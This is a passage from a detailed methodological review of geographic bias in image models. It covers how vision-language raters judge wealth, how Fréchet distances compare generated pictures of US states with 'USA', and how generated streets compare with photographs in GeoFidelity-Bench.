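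Leaving the country's name out of the rating instructions would not prevent this, because these models are good at recognising places. *AI Sees Your Location* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities. In the part of the test covering 60 large cities around the world, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model from the same family as GeoDiv's rater, named the right country 85% of the time.

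The four models were less accurate in poorer places. On average, they named the right city for 48.8% of images from developed cities and 41.7% of those from developing ones. Gemini named the right city about equally often in both groups (62.5% and 61.7%), but it named the right country more often for developed cities (90% against 82%). A city counts as "developed" here if it is among the 50 with the most millionaires, which is weak evidence about its ordinary streets. An earlier version of the paper, *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (2025), gives results by country for a second set of cities, in which Gemini named the right country for every American image but only 78% of Nigerian ones.

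The study claims that the models tend to place tidy or high-rise scenes in rich countries. This is more relevant to wealth ratings than lower accuracy, which does not by itself lead to lower ratings. GPT-4o mistook modern streets in Cape Town for San Diego and Nice. Meta's LLaMA model mistook a clean, orderly street in Brasília for Sydney and a high-rise view of Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, for New York. A rating model with this tendency might treat a smart street as untypical of Africa, or an African setting as a sign of poverty.

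However, Huang and colleagues gave only a handful of examples and did not count how often this happens. In one counterexample, Gemini mistook a rural-looking street in Madrid for one in Seville, which is in the same rich country. GPT-4o did not strongly favour rich continents when it misplaced African images either. It placed 2.9% of African images in Europe or North America and 8.5% in Asia or South America.

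Other evidence suggests that models favour familiar places, whether or not they are rich. *World in a Frame* (2025) tested recognition of cultural items instead of streets. Wrong guesses for African and Asian countries tended to be India or China, and those for Europe and North America tended to be the United States. Within countries, models tend to guess big cities. In one part of the test by Huang and colleagues, 10% of the Nigerian images came from Lagos, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 44% of the time. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found a similar bias towards core cities in South Korea. If a model's information about Nigeria is mostly about Lagos, its ratings may be a poor guide to what is ordinary in the rest of the country.

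### Bias in ratings of wealth

A few studies have tested ratings directly. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same rater as GeoDiv, along with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models scored 3,000 real street views from 0 to 100 for wealth, safety, beauty and three other qualities, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions.

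Wealth scores changed the most, by an average of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations depending on the model. Across all six qualities, the default scores were closest to those from a European and North American viewpoint and furthest from those from a sub-Saharan African one.

The effect is small compared with the gap in GeoDiv. If affluence ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is about 0.2 points, while the gap between the richest-looking and poorest-looking countries is 1.22. But Zhao and colleagues changed the viewpoint they told the model to adopt and kept the street the same, so their result can't show how much a rater marks down a street because it looks Nigerian.

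He, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *UrbanFeel*. They showed models 100 street photographs and labelled each as Paris, Milan, Washington, Mexico City, Cape Town or Kuala Lumpur, regardless of where it was taken. Many of the models gave different judgments when the label changed, but not always in favour of rich cities. GPT-4o called fewer streets wealthy when the label was Paris or Milan, sometimes fewer than when it was Cape Town. He and colleagues suggest that an ordinary street falls short of the standard the model associates with Paris. A model that rates images this way would make rich countries look poorer and so understate the gap that GeoDiv reports.

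*From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) found an effect in the opposite direction. Vision-language models described the same chart more positively when its label named a high-income country. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

GeoDiv's rater gave FLUX.1's pictures of Nigerian houses an average of 4.15 for affluence, so it does not give low scores to every picture made from a prompt about Nigeria. This is only a partial check, because the houses look like those in an American suburb and the rater may not have identified them as Nigerian.

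The affluence scale may itself introduce bias. In the version that human raters saw, the lowest level includes dirt and disrepair, and the highest includes spotless surroundings. A well-kept house can therefore lose points for standing on bare earth, even if its owners are well off. This may partly explain why Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's Nigerian houses scored 3.81 for maintenance but only 2.18 for affluence.

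### Agreement with human raters

Basu and colleagues compared the machine's ratings with those of residents in 14 countries. Three residents of each country rated 40 pictures of it, four for each subject. The average rank correlation between the machine's ratings and the residents' was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. The residents' ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with one another, so the machine's ratings matched the average person's about as well as one could expect.

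Agreement on affluence ranged from 0.62 in Egypt to 0.90 in Mexico, and agreement on maintenance was as low as 0.37 in the UK. The team could not find raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so one of the three countries that looked poorest had no human check.

A larger problem is that each correlation compares pictures within one country, so it cannot detect an error that shifts all of that country's ratings equally. Suppose residents rate four pictures of their country 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the machine rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the machine's ratings make the country look one point poorer. An error of that size in a few countries would account for most of the 1.22-point gap.

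Comparing the residents' average ratings between countries would not settle the matter, because people in different countries may mean different things by "moderate affluence". A better test would have raters in all the countries score the same pictures, which would show how strict each group is.

GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people about as well as Gemini did, and Qwen's variety scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with Gemini's on the FLUX.1 pictures, so the results do not depend on one company's model. But models trained on similar material could make the same mistakes.

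Human ratings may also show more variety than the machine's. In a separate experiment, Indian raters scored pictures of India that three of the image models had made from ordinary prompts. Their ratings gave affluence variety scores between 0.52 and 0.62. The scores from the machine's ratings averaged about 0.36 across all countries, and India's was among the lowest. Disagreement among the raters, which spreads out the ratings, may explain some of the difference, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that India's pictures hardly vary in wealth.

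Mistakes in answering questions can have a similar effect on the machine's scores. Gemini's answers about backgrounds matched those of most human raters 85% of the time. Suppose a set shows only paved roads, and the machine misreads 15% of them, spread evenly over the three other possible answers. The set should score 0 for variety, but it would score 0.27, not far below the generated backgrounds' average of 0.31. Such random mistakes raise the scores of uniform sets more than those of varied ones, so they tend to hide differences between sets.

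These problems matter much less when comparing generated and real pictures of the same country. If the rater marks down every scene that looks Nigerian, it marks down photographs of Nigeria too. To test whether a model makes Nigeria look too poor, it would therefore be safer to compare the average ratings of generated scenes and photographs of Nigeria than to compare Nigeria with Japan.

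## American states and capitals compared with a prompt for the whole country

Beneduce and colleagues compared a model's pictures of the United States with other pictures from the same model, without using raters or photographs. They first posted the study in June 2025 and published a fuller version at the GeoAI 2026 conference.

Every prompt began "A photorealistic high-resolution street-view photo of" and ended with one of 101 place names: the 50 states, their capitals and "USA". FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large each made 150 pictures per name, or 15,150 pictures per model. The prompts left out weather, time of day and style so that only the name changed. Every name also used the same sequence of random seeds, which removes one source of chance differences between places. A small version of DINOv2 then turned the central square of each picture into an embedding of 384 numbers.

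### The Fréchet distance

To compare two places, the team used the Fréchet distance, the usual score for how closely a generator's output matches a collection of real images. The calculation reduces each image set to μ, the mean of its embeddings, and Σ, their covariance:

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets' centres, and the second measures the mismatch in their spreads. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The second term is zero when both sets vary by the same amount in the same features, and it grows when one set varies more than the other or when they vary in different features, such as one mainly in greenery and the other mainly in building height.

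With a single feature, the formula becomes much simpler:

D = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Here m is a set's average and s is its standard deviation. Suppose the buildings in one place's pictures average 2 storeys with a standard deviation of 1, and those in another's average 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The distance between the two sets is 9 + 4 = 13. If both averages were 5, the distance would still be 4 because their spreads differ.

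Both terms are squares, so a score four times as large means that two places are twice as far apart. The scores have no natural unit, so a score of 500 is hard to interpret without scores for other pairs of places, or for two sets of images from the same prompt.

### Regional groups

The team measured the distance between every pair of states and used a standard clustering method to sort the states into groups with similar pictures. The method starts with each state on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups that fit together best, until the next merger would exceed a chosen limit. This gave ten groups for FLUX and nine for Stable Diffusion. Several match familiar regions:

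| Region | FLUX.1-schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain West | Alaska, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Oregon, Washington, Wyoming | Alaska, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Oregon |
| Desert | Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico, Utah | Arizona, California, Nevada, New Mexico |
| New England | Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont, plus West Virginia | All six New England states, plus Delaware, Maryland and Virginia |

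No prompt named a region, and DINOv2 learned without geographic labels, so the regional features must be in the pictures. The capitals grouped partly by size, with Atlanta, Austin, Indianapolis and Oklahoma City in the same group in both models.

Beneduce and colleagues set the merging limits themselves and matched the groups to regions by eye. A stricter test would check across all 1,225 pairs of states whether states that are close on the map also have similar pictures, then repeat the calculation with the state names shuffled. The test would very probably confirm the link between geography and similar pictures, since four states picked at random would rarely form a single block on the map as Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah do.

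One of FLUX's groups contains Illinois, Kansas, Michigan, New Jersey, New York and Oklahoma, which do not form a region. All six are among the 14 states closest to "USA". FLUX may have generated much the same generic street for each of them. If so, it distinguishes the states less consistently than the regional groups suggest.

### Distances to "USA"

In FLUX, the squared distance from "USA" was smallest for New Jersey, at 332, and largest for Hawaii, at 2,595. In Stable Diffusion, it ranged from 414 for Illinois to 3,353 for Arizona. In both models, the largest squared distance was about eight times the smallest, so the furthest state was a little under three times as far from "USA" as the nearest. The order of the states is similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

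Beneduce and colleagues conclude that both models picture "USA" as a dense metropolis and leave out rural states and smaller cities. If distance from "USA" reflected how rural a state is, the most urban states should be the closest. Many of them are not:

| State | Share of people in urban areas, 2020 | Distance in FLUX (rank) | Distance in Stable Diffusion (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 93.8% | 332 (1) | 1,006 (7) |
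| Illinois | 86.9% | 414 (3) | 414 (1) |
| Mississippi | 46.3% | 696 (13) | 1,808 (22) |
| Kansas | 72.3% | 697 (14) | 1,620 (18) |
| Vermont | 35.1% | 1,654 (38) | 2,299 (34) |
| California | 94.2% | 1,962 (46) | 2,283 (33) |
| Arizona | 89.3% | 1,971 (47) | 3,353 (50) |
| Florida | 91.5% | 1,989 (48) | 2,546 (38) |
| Hawaii | 86.1% | 2,595 (50) | 3,140 (48) |

Across the 50 states, the rank correlation between urban share of the population and closeness to "USA" is only 0.04 in FLUX and 0.11 in Stable Diffusion. Region matters far more. In FLUX, all 13 western states are among the 18 furthest from "USA", and in Stable Diffusion all but Washington are. Yet the West is the most urban region, with 88.9% of its people living in urban areas compared with 80.0% nationally, and California and Nevada are the two most urban states (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022).

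Density still seems to play some part. Among the 37 states outside the West, the more urban ones tend to be closer to "USA", with a rank correlation of about 0.45 in both models. Florida, with its palm trees and beaches, is the main exception.

The urban share is a rough guide to what streets look like, because the U.S. Census Bureau counts suburbs as urban, like Manhattan, and even a town of 5,000 people can qualify. More importantly, the distances compare pictures, not the states themselves. FLUX may well draw "California" as a palm-lined coast road although most Californians live in cities and suburbs. In that case, California's rank shows that the "USA" pictures contain few such roads, but not that they consist of skyscrapers.

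The "USA" pictures themselves are the most direct evidence that the model depicts the country as a metropolis, and the examples in the study do show dense city streets. Beneduce and colleagues write that small downtowns appear rarely, if ever, but they don't give a count. Sorting the 150 pictures into downtowns, suburbs, small towns and open country would take an afternoon, and the result would be easier to interpret than any of the distances.

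### Capitals drawn as other places

The models drew some small state capitals as if they were in other countries. FLUX gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European streets, and the three formed a separate group. Stable Diffusion made Bismarck look German and Pierre look French, and it gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, ancient Greek architecture. The team counts Dover as misdrawn by both models.

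| Capital | FLUX: distance to "USA" (rank) | Stable Diffusion: distance to "USA" (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfort, Kentucky | 2,968 (50) | 1,655 (30) |
| Montpelier, Vermont | 2,481 (46) | 2,092 (38) |
| Pierre, South Dakota | 2,522 (47) | 2,963 (47) |
| Dover, Delaware | 2,531 (48) | 3,840 (50) |
| Bismarck, North Dakota | 1,431 (37) | 3,193 (48) |
| Olympia, Washington | 1,446 (38) | 3,431 (49) |

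The two models mostly confuse different capitals. FLUX's images of Bismarck are grouped with those of Albany, Columbus and Lincoln, and Stable Diffusion's images of Frankfort with those of Richmond and Trenton. An ambiguous name is therefore not enough to cause the error, and what each model learned about the town must also matter. Beneduce and colleagues suggest that sparse or uneven training data may contribute.

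The prompts named the capital without the state. Someone who asks for a street in "Dover" could mean the English port, so a picture of England isn't clearly a mistake. This ambiguity is especially common in American names. In the place-name database used in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 55.6% of the 3,200 American names belong to more than one place within the United States, compared with 19.2% of Romanian names and 9.3% of Brazilian ones. Prompts for "Olympia, Washington" and "Pierre, South Dakota" would show whether the models can draw these towns when the name is unambiguous.

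A model can also mix two meanings in one picture. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of ambiguous words, gives the example of "beetle", which produced a Volkswagen-like car shaped like an insect. Stable Diffusion's pictures of Olympia could similarly show Greek ruins, an American main street with Greek columns, or some of each. The Fréchet distance would be large in each case.

State names can also be ambiguous. The rankings list "State of New York" for FLUX but "New York" for Stable Diffusion. If these were the prompts, Stable Diffusion may have drawn the city. In that case, the third place of "New York" would show that the "USA" images look like New York City, but it would be weak evidence that they look like the rest of the state.

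These errors weaken the argument about small capitals. Beneduce and colleagues note that larger capitals such as Boston and Raleigh are close to "USA" and smaller ones such as Juneau are far away. But each model drew four of its five capitals furthest from "USA" as somewhere else, so these are far away because they look foreign, whatever their size. The fifth in FLUX is Saint Paul, which lies next to Minneapolis in a large metropolitan area. The fifth in Stable Diffusion is Juneau, the only one of the ten that clearly fits the argument.

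The rest of the ranking doesn't follow size closely either. Phoenix, the most populous state capital, with more than 1.6 million people, ranks 39th in FLUX and 33rd in Stable Diffusion. Trenton, with about 90,000, ranks 13th and 29th. Madison is the closest capital in FLUX but ranks 39th in Stable Diffusion.

### The effect of small image sets

Each distance is calculated from 150 pictures per place, using embeddings with 384 dimensions. That many pictures are enough to estimate a set's average embedding fairly well, but not how the embeddings vary around it. A set of 150 pictures can vary in at most 149 independent directions, so its estimated variance in the other 235 is exactly zero, even if more pictures from the model would vary in those directions too. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, list this problem among the main drawbacks of the Fréchet distance.

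The shortage of pictures tends to make distances too large. Two sets from the same prompt should have a distance of zero, but by chance they will vary in somewhat different directions, and the formula counts this mismatch as a real difference. In the worst case, with variance spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, two sets of 150 pictures from the same source would appear to be separated by roughly the total variance of one set. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in far fewer dimensions, so the error is probably much smaller, but it isn't negligible.

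*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how many pictures the calculation needs when the embeddings are normally distributed. With the usual method, the number grows with the square of the number of dimensions. For 384 dimensions, that square is about 147,000, nearly a thousand times the number of pictures in each set here. Chen and colleagues also designed a better method and proved that no other can improve on it by more than a constant factor, but the number of pictures it needs still grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

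Using 150 pictures for every place does not make the error cancel out, because its size depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed this in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They trained two networks of identical design and found that which one scored better depended on the number of pictures used. In the American study, each place name acts like a separate generator. A state whose pictures vary a lot will usually have a larger error, so it may look further from "USA" than it is.

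Chong and Forsyth also proposed a correction. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pictures, so researchers can measure the distance at several values of N, fit a line against 1/N, and extend it to an infinite number of pictures. Suppose a state's distance is 700 with 75 pictures and 550 with 150. Doubling the pictures halves the error, so the remaining error equals the drop of 150, and the corrected distance is 400. But Chong and Forsyth worked from pools of 50,000 pictures, and the straight line may no longer be a good approximation when there are fewer pictures than dimensions.

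Evidence from medical imaging suggests that sample size doesn't explain the largest gaps in the American study. When *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured the same medical images in sets of different sizes, the median Fréchet distance was 29% higher with 50 images than with 600. An error of that size could change the order of states with similar distances, such as Mississippi (696) and Kansas (697), but it couldn't explain the gap between New Jersey (332) and Hawaii (2,595).

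The smallest distances are harder to judge. The team could make a second set of 150 "USA" pictures with new starting noise and measure its distance from the first. If the result were around 300, FLUX's pictures of "New Jersey" would be practically indistinguishable from its pictures of "USA". The team could also repeat the ranking with different numbers of pictures, as Basu and colleagues did for their variety scores.

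### Why the ranking cannot prove a collapse

Even perfect estimates of these distances would not answer the main question, because a national set that includes every kind of place can produce the same ranking as one that shows a single kind.

Suppose a country has three equally common types of place, and a single number describes how a street looks. Pictures of the first type centre on 0, those of the second on 5 and those of the third on 10, and each type has a variance of 1. One model answers the country prompt with all three types in equal parts. Its national set has a mean of 5. Its variance is the variance within the types plus the variance between their centres:

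1 + (25 + 0 + 25) / 3 = 17.7

The standard deviation is 4.2, compared with 1 for each type, so the difference in spread adds (4.2 − 1)², or about 10, to every distance. A second model shows only the middle type.

| Distance from the national set to | First type | Middle type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that includes all three types | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Model that shows only the middle type | 25 | 0 | 25 |

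In both rows, the middle type is closest and the other two are tied, so a researcher who saw only the ranking couldn't tell the models apart. A type in the middle ranks first simply because it is nearest to the average.

Large ratios don't settle the question either. Suppose the first type makes up 80% of the country's streets and the other two make up 10% each. A set that reproduces these shares exactly has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 11.25, and its distances to the three types are about 8, 18 and 78. The largest distance is about ten times the smallest, a bigger ratio than in the American study, even though the set leaves nothing out.

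The smallest distance as a percentage of the largest is slightly more informative. A set that covers many types has a wider spread than any one of them, so it can't be very close to any. In the example with equal shares, its smallest distance is 29% of its largest. New Jersey's distance is 13% of Hawaii's, and Illinois's is 12% of Arizona's. These figures look more like those of a narrow national set, but in the example with unequal shares, the complete set gives 10%. The percentage also depends on how much the pictures vary within each state, which Beneduce and colleagues don't report.

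### Comparing the spreads directly

The question of collapse is about how much the "USA" pictures differ from one another, and the most direct test is to compare their spread with that of all the states' pictures pooled together. The total variance V of a set is the trace of its covariance, that is, the sum of the variances in all 384 dimensions. With equal numbers of pictures per state,

V(pooled) = average of V(state) + average of ‖μ(state) − μ(pooled)‖²

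The first part is the variety within a typical state, and the second is the variety between states. A "USA" set that covered the whole country would have a total variance close to V(pooled). One that showed a single kind of place would have a total variance close to the first part alone. A simple score puts the result on a scale:

coverage = (V(USA) − average of V(state)) / (V(pooled) − average of V(state))

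In the example with three equal types, the complete set scores 1 and the set with only the middle type scores 0. A national set with a variance of 6 would score (6 − 1) / 16.7, or 0.3.

This test doesn't have the sample-size problem of the Fréchet distance. Total variance is a sum of variances, which 150 pictures can estimate without bias, and it doesn't require estimating the shape of the spread. The team already has the pictures it needs, including 7,500 of the states. It could draw three pictures at random from each state to make a pooled set of 150, and repeat the draw many times to see how much the result varies by chance.

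Using the same number of images for each state gives Wyoming the same weight as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. Researchers could run the test again with states weighted by population. If the "USA" set had much less variety than both the equal and weighted pools, the choice of weights would hardly matter.

A high coverage score wouldn't prove that the "USA" set resembles the country. Its pictures might vary in weather or camera angle and still all show downtowns. Berthet and colleagues point out that two very different sets can share the same mean and covariance, which makes the Fréchet distance between them zero. For instance, on a scale of building density, a set of half open farmland at 0 and half skyscrapers at 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A set of mostly middling towns could have the same two values.

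The distance that Berthet and colleagues propose as an alternative would detect this difference. They project the embeddings of both sets onto a line in a random direction, sort the values of each set and compare them pair by pair, then average over many directions. In theory, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In their tests, it worked about as well with 5,000 pictures as the Fréchet distance did with 50,000, and it was still informative with 1,000 or 2,000. To use it, the American study would need more pictures of "USA".

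A street version of the test that Teotia and colleagues ran on everyday objects would show which features are missing from the "USA" set. It would count how often deserts, palm trees, farmland, detached houses and towers appear in that set, and how often the same model draws each one when a prompt asks for it. A feature that appears on request but almost never in the "USA" set would clearly be lost when the prompt covers the whole country.

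A pool of state pictures could have the same fault within each state, because the pictures for "California" may leave out places like Sacramento just as those for "USA" may leave out places like Juneau. Beneduce and colleagues compared states with each other and capitals with each other, but they did not compare any state with its own capital. They have the pictures to do so, although they would first have to exclude the capitals that the models drew in the wrong country.

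## Generated streets compared with photographs of the same streets

To check whether a model's picture of Juneau looks like the city, researchers need real photographs of it, and the result can depend heavily on which photographs they choose.

### Search results and household objects

For whole cities, Tan cites Jang and colleagues (2024), who used OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to generate 20 streetscapes for each of 64 cities. They compared these with the top 30 Google image results for each city's name, using a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. The average score was 0.575, where 1 means identical. Thirty people also rated one pair of pictures per city, with an average rating of 3.4 out of 7. The correlation between their ratings and the computed scores was only 0.23 and could be due to chance.

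Search results are a poor way to measure stereotypes, because they favour what a city is famous for. Brussels scored highest, and DALL·E 2 had drawn the guildhalls on its best-known square. Tokyo scored lowest, and its generated images showed ordinary daytime streets, while search results for cities known for their nightlife tend to include more night scenes. A model can therefore score lower for drawing streets that residents would recognise.

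*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of everyday objects instead, mainly from GeoDE, which Basu and colleagues later used for GeoDiv. It tested five image models in May and June 2023 on 27 objects in six world regions, with 180 generated pictures and 180 photographs for each combination.

The two main scores, precision and coverage, are based on the embeddings of the photographs. The program draws a sphere around each photograph that reaches one of its nearest neighbours. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere, and coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs show cars on dirt roads and 90 show cars in towns. A model that generates only convincing pictures of cars on dirt roads could have a precision of 100%, but its coverage would be about 10%.

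When the prompt named a region, generated pictures of Africa, East Asia and West Asia tended to score lower on both measures than those of Europe and the Americas. Generated cars in Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in the GeoDE photographs. Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage for most models and regions. Two later Stable Diffusion models scored lower than version 1.5, which fits the decline in variety that Basu and colleagues found.

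A follow-up study, *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024), cut each picture from version 1.5 into object and background and scored the two separately. Average precision was 0.617 for objects and 0.481 for backgrounds, and the gaps between regions were 1.7 times as large for backgrounds. Background coverage was twice as high for Southeast Asia as for Africa, where the model rarely drew paved streets or buildings. Changing prompts such as "car in Africa" to the form "African car" raised background coverage in the lowest-scoring region from 0.278 to 0.423.

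Africa's background precision was still high. A few GeoDE photographs show sandy, empty ground, and the spheres around some of them each contained more than 50 generated pictures. Stereotyped pictures can therefore score well on realism if the stereotype is true of a few places.

The choice of photographs can reverse a result. Hall and colleagues repeated their test with Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote places. Adding the region to the prompt lowered most models' scores against GeoDE but raised the scores for Africa against Dollar Street, probably because Dollar Street's photographs look more like the stereotype. Neither collection is a random sample of African scenes, so neither result shows how typical the generated pictures are.

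### Photographs of 112 named streets

Photographs of a single street leave less room for this kind of choice. In June 2026, Tan released GeoFidelity-Bench, which pairs each of its 112 streets with its own set of photographs. Each is a stretch of a named street, between 500 metres and 2 kilometres long and no more than about 6 kilometres from the city centre. The photographs come from Mapillary and had to pass automatic checks for daylight, sharpness and content, including a rule that buildings fill at least 3% of the picture. The benchmark has 7,563 photographs across 25 cities, or about 68 per street.

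Six open models drew four pictures of each block for each version of the prompt. Five of the models date from 2024, and Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023. The main score, panel similarity, compares the average embeddings of the pictures and the photographs:

similarity = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

Here g is the average vector for the generated pictures and r is that for the photographs. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

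| Model | City and country only | With street and neighbourhood | With coordinates as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.512 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.432 | 0.515 | 0.516 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.465 | 0.499 | 0.507 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.456 | 0.484 | 0.496 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.458 | 0.477 | 0.478 |

The oldest model's images had the highest similarity to the photographs with every prompt. Adding the street and neighbourhood to the prompt raised similarity by 0.036 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.029 to 0.042. Nearly 40% of that gain came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which had the lowest similarity before the addition. The other five models gained 0.026 on average. Adding coordinates raised similarity by another 0.004. The models received the coordinates as ordinary text, so this result is weak evidence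 about models that take coordinates as a direct input.

A longer prompt might help even if the model knows nothing about the street. To check this, Tan replaced the correct names with those of another block in the benchmark, usually in the same city. A wrong street name lowered similarity by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. A wrong neighbourhood lowered it by 0.007, and getting both wrong, by 0.011. So less than a third of the 0.036 gain depends on correct names. The rest probably comes from simply asking for a street in a neighbourhood, which may produce fewer skylines and more ordinary streets.

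### Picking out the right street

A generated picture can be fairly similar to its own street but just as similar to another, so Tan's retrieval test compares each picture with up to five panels: its own block, two other blocks in the same city, and two blocks in other cities. A picture passes if its own block is the closest match.

Generated pictures succeeded 40% of the time. Tan also set aside four photographs of each block and ran them through the same test, and these succeeded 86% of the time.

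With five panels, random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but that is too low a standard. A good generic picture of a Paris street will usually look more like the three Paris panels than the two from other cities, which leaves a one in three chance of matching the right street. A few cities have only one or two blocks in the benchmark, so there are fewer wrong panels from the same city. Allowing for this, a model that always got the city right but had no information about the street would succeed about 36% of the time.

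Prompts that name only the city give results close to that figure. Tan reports that local names raised the success rate by between 4.0 and 5.4 percentage points, depending on which city the calculation leaves out, so the rate without them must be about 35%. With both names wrong, it was 34%. The correct names therefore carry some information about the street, but they close only about a tenth of the gap between city-only prompts and the real photographs.

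Tan notes that the gain may reflect associations with place names, so the models may not need to know the street itself. For example, "boulevard" suggests a wide road, and the name of a financial district suggests towers. In pictures made from city names, the models often got broad features right, such as tropical plants, the width of European streets and the density of signs in Tokyo, but they often missed kerbs, lane markings, shopfronts and the position of poles.

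The six models' success rates range from 37.5% to 42.2%. Each rate has a margin of error of at least 4.5 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. PixArt-Σ and HunyuanDiT have the highest rates but are in the lower half for panel similarity, which suggests the two scores measure different things.

The photographs can also help test Ye's continental claim. Across all 300 pairs of cities, distance on the map correlated at only 0.18 with visual distance between the real photographs. Tan has released the pictures that the models generated from city names, so researchers could run the same calculation on them. A much stronger correlation would suggest that the models exaggerate how alike neighbouring countries look, although 25 large city centres are weak evidence about the rest of each country.

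### How much of the gap is geography?

Tan also measured how well photographs of other streets match each target. Those from the same country had a panel similarity of 0.710, compared with 0.499 for generated pictures of the target street. Several features of the comparison exaggerate this gap, so it does not establish that a random photograph from the same country is a better guide to a street than a picture generated for it.

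"Same country" nearly always means "same city", because the benchmark includes only one city for 21 of its 23 countries. For most targets, the competing photographs therefore show other streets within a few kilometres.

Averaging also raises scores more for photographs than for generated pictures. When Tan compared pictures with the panels one at a time, photographs of the right street scored 0.734 and generated pictures 0.451. Averaging each set of four first raised these scores to 0.902 and 0.499, because it cancels out much of what is specific to each picture. The photographs gain more because they differ more from one another.

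The size of the gain gives a rough measure of variety. If four embeddings each have length 1 and their average similarity to one another is c, the squared length of their mean is

(1 + 3c) / 4

Dividing the one-at-a-time score by the averaged score gives the length of the mean, which is about 0.81 for the photographs and 0.90 for the generated pictures. This makes c about 0.55 and 0.76, respectively. Tan's separate penalty for low variety implies nearly the same difference. The generated pictures of a street therefore vary less than real photographs of it. Some of this difference is harmless, since photographers point their cameras in different directions and every prompt asked for a clear day.

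In one-at-a-time comparisons with the target, photographs of other streets in the same city scored 0.557 and 0.526, while the generated pictures scored 0.451. That difference of about 0.1 is half the gap in the averaged scores.

Part of the remaining difference may exist because the pictures are synthetic. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examined embeddings from DINOv2, the vision model that Tan uses. Generated pictures formed patterns distinct from those of real photographs, although the difference was smaller for newer generators. A generated picture could therefore score lower even if it showed every building correctly.

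Tan's results are direct evidence of such a penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy, one of the scores, measures the distance between two whole sets of embeddings, and lower is better. Generated pictures of the target street scored 0.498, while photographs of random streets around the world scored 0.249. Those photographs contain no information about the target street, so geography cannot explain why they scored better. The cause must be the synthetic look of the generated pictures, their framing or their low variety.

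The retrieval test is less exposed to this problem, because all the panels a picture can match are real. If being synthetic only added something unrelated to any place, it would shrink every similarity by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged. The one-at-a-time scores allow a check:

| Panel | Photographs of the target | Generated pictures of the target | Generated as a share of real |
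|---|---|---|---|
| Target street | 0.734 | 0.451 | 61% |
| Another street in the same city | 0.557 | 0.449 | 81% |
| A second street in the same city | 0.526 | 0.426 | 81% |
| A city with the same driving side | 0.193 | 0.143 | 74% |
| A random other city | 0.204 | 0.150 | 74% |

Generated pictures are about a fifth to a quarter less similar to photographs of other streets than real photographs are, but nearly two fifths less similar to photographs of their own street. A general difference between synthetic images and photographs does not explain the larger drop. The generated pictures seem to keep most of the city's general look but lack what distinguishes the street.

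However, the score for real photographs may be too high. Mapillary contributors often upload long sequences from one trip, so a test photograph could come from the same camera, a few seconds after one in the panel, and match partly because of the light or the dashboard. Setting aside whole trips instead of single photographs would remove this advantage. Streets that cross can also share photographs, which causes an error in the opposite direction by making a wrong street look closer than it should. The near tie between 0.451 and 0.449 does not depend on the score for real photographs, and it is the clearest sign that the models hardly distinguish between streets in the same city.

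### Why text-match scores miss the error

Developers often check pictures with CLIP, a model that gives images and texts embeddings in the same space. A picture scores higher when its embedding is closer to that of its prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced this measure for evaluating captions of existing images, where it agreed well with people's judgments.

For streets, the match between a picture and its text prompt is nearly useless as a test of location. Across Tan's 672 sets of four pictures, its correlation with success in the retrieval test was 0.04. As a predictor of whether all four pictures in a set would succeed, it scored 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. Among the quarter of sets with the highest text match, 46% contained no picture that matched its own street, compared with 47% of all sets. Removing the instructions about style and weather from the text raised the correlation only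 to 0.11.

Tan then kept the pictures the same and changed the names in the text. Replacing both the street and neighbourhood names lowered the average score by only 0.0047, and the wrong names scored at least as high as the right ones in 35% of sets. Few training captions name ordinary streets, so CLIP probably learned little about most of them.

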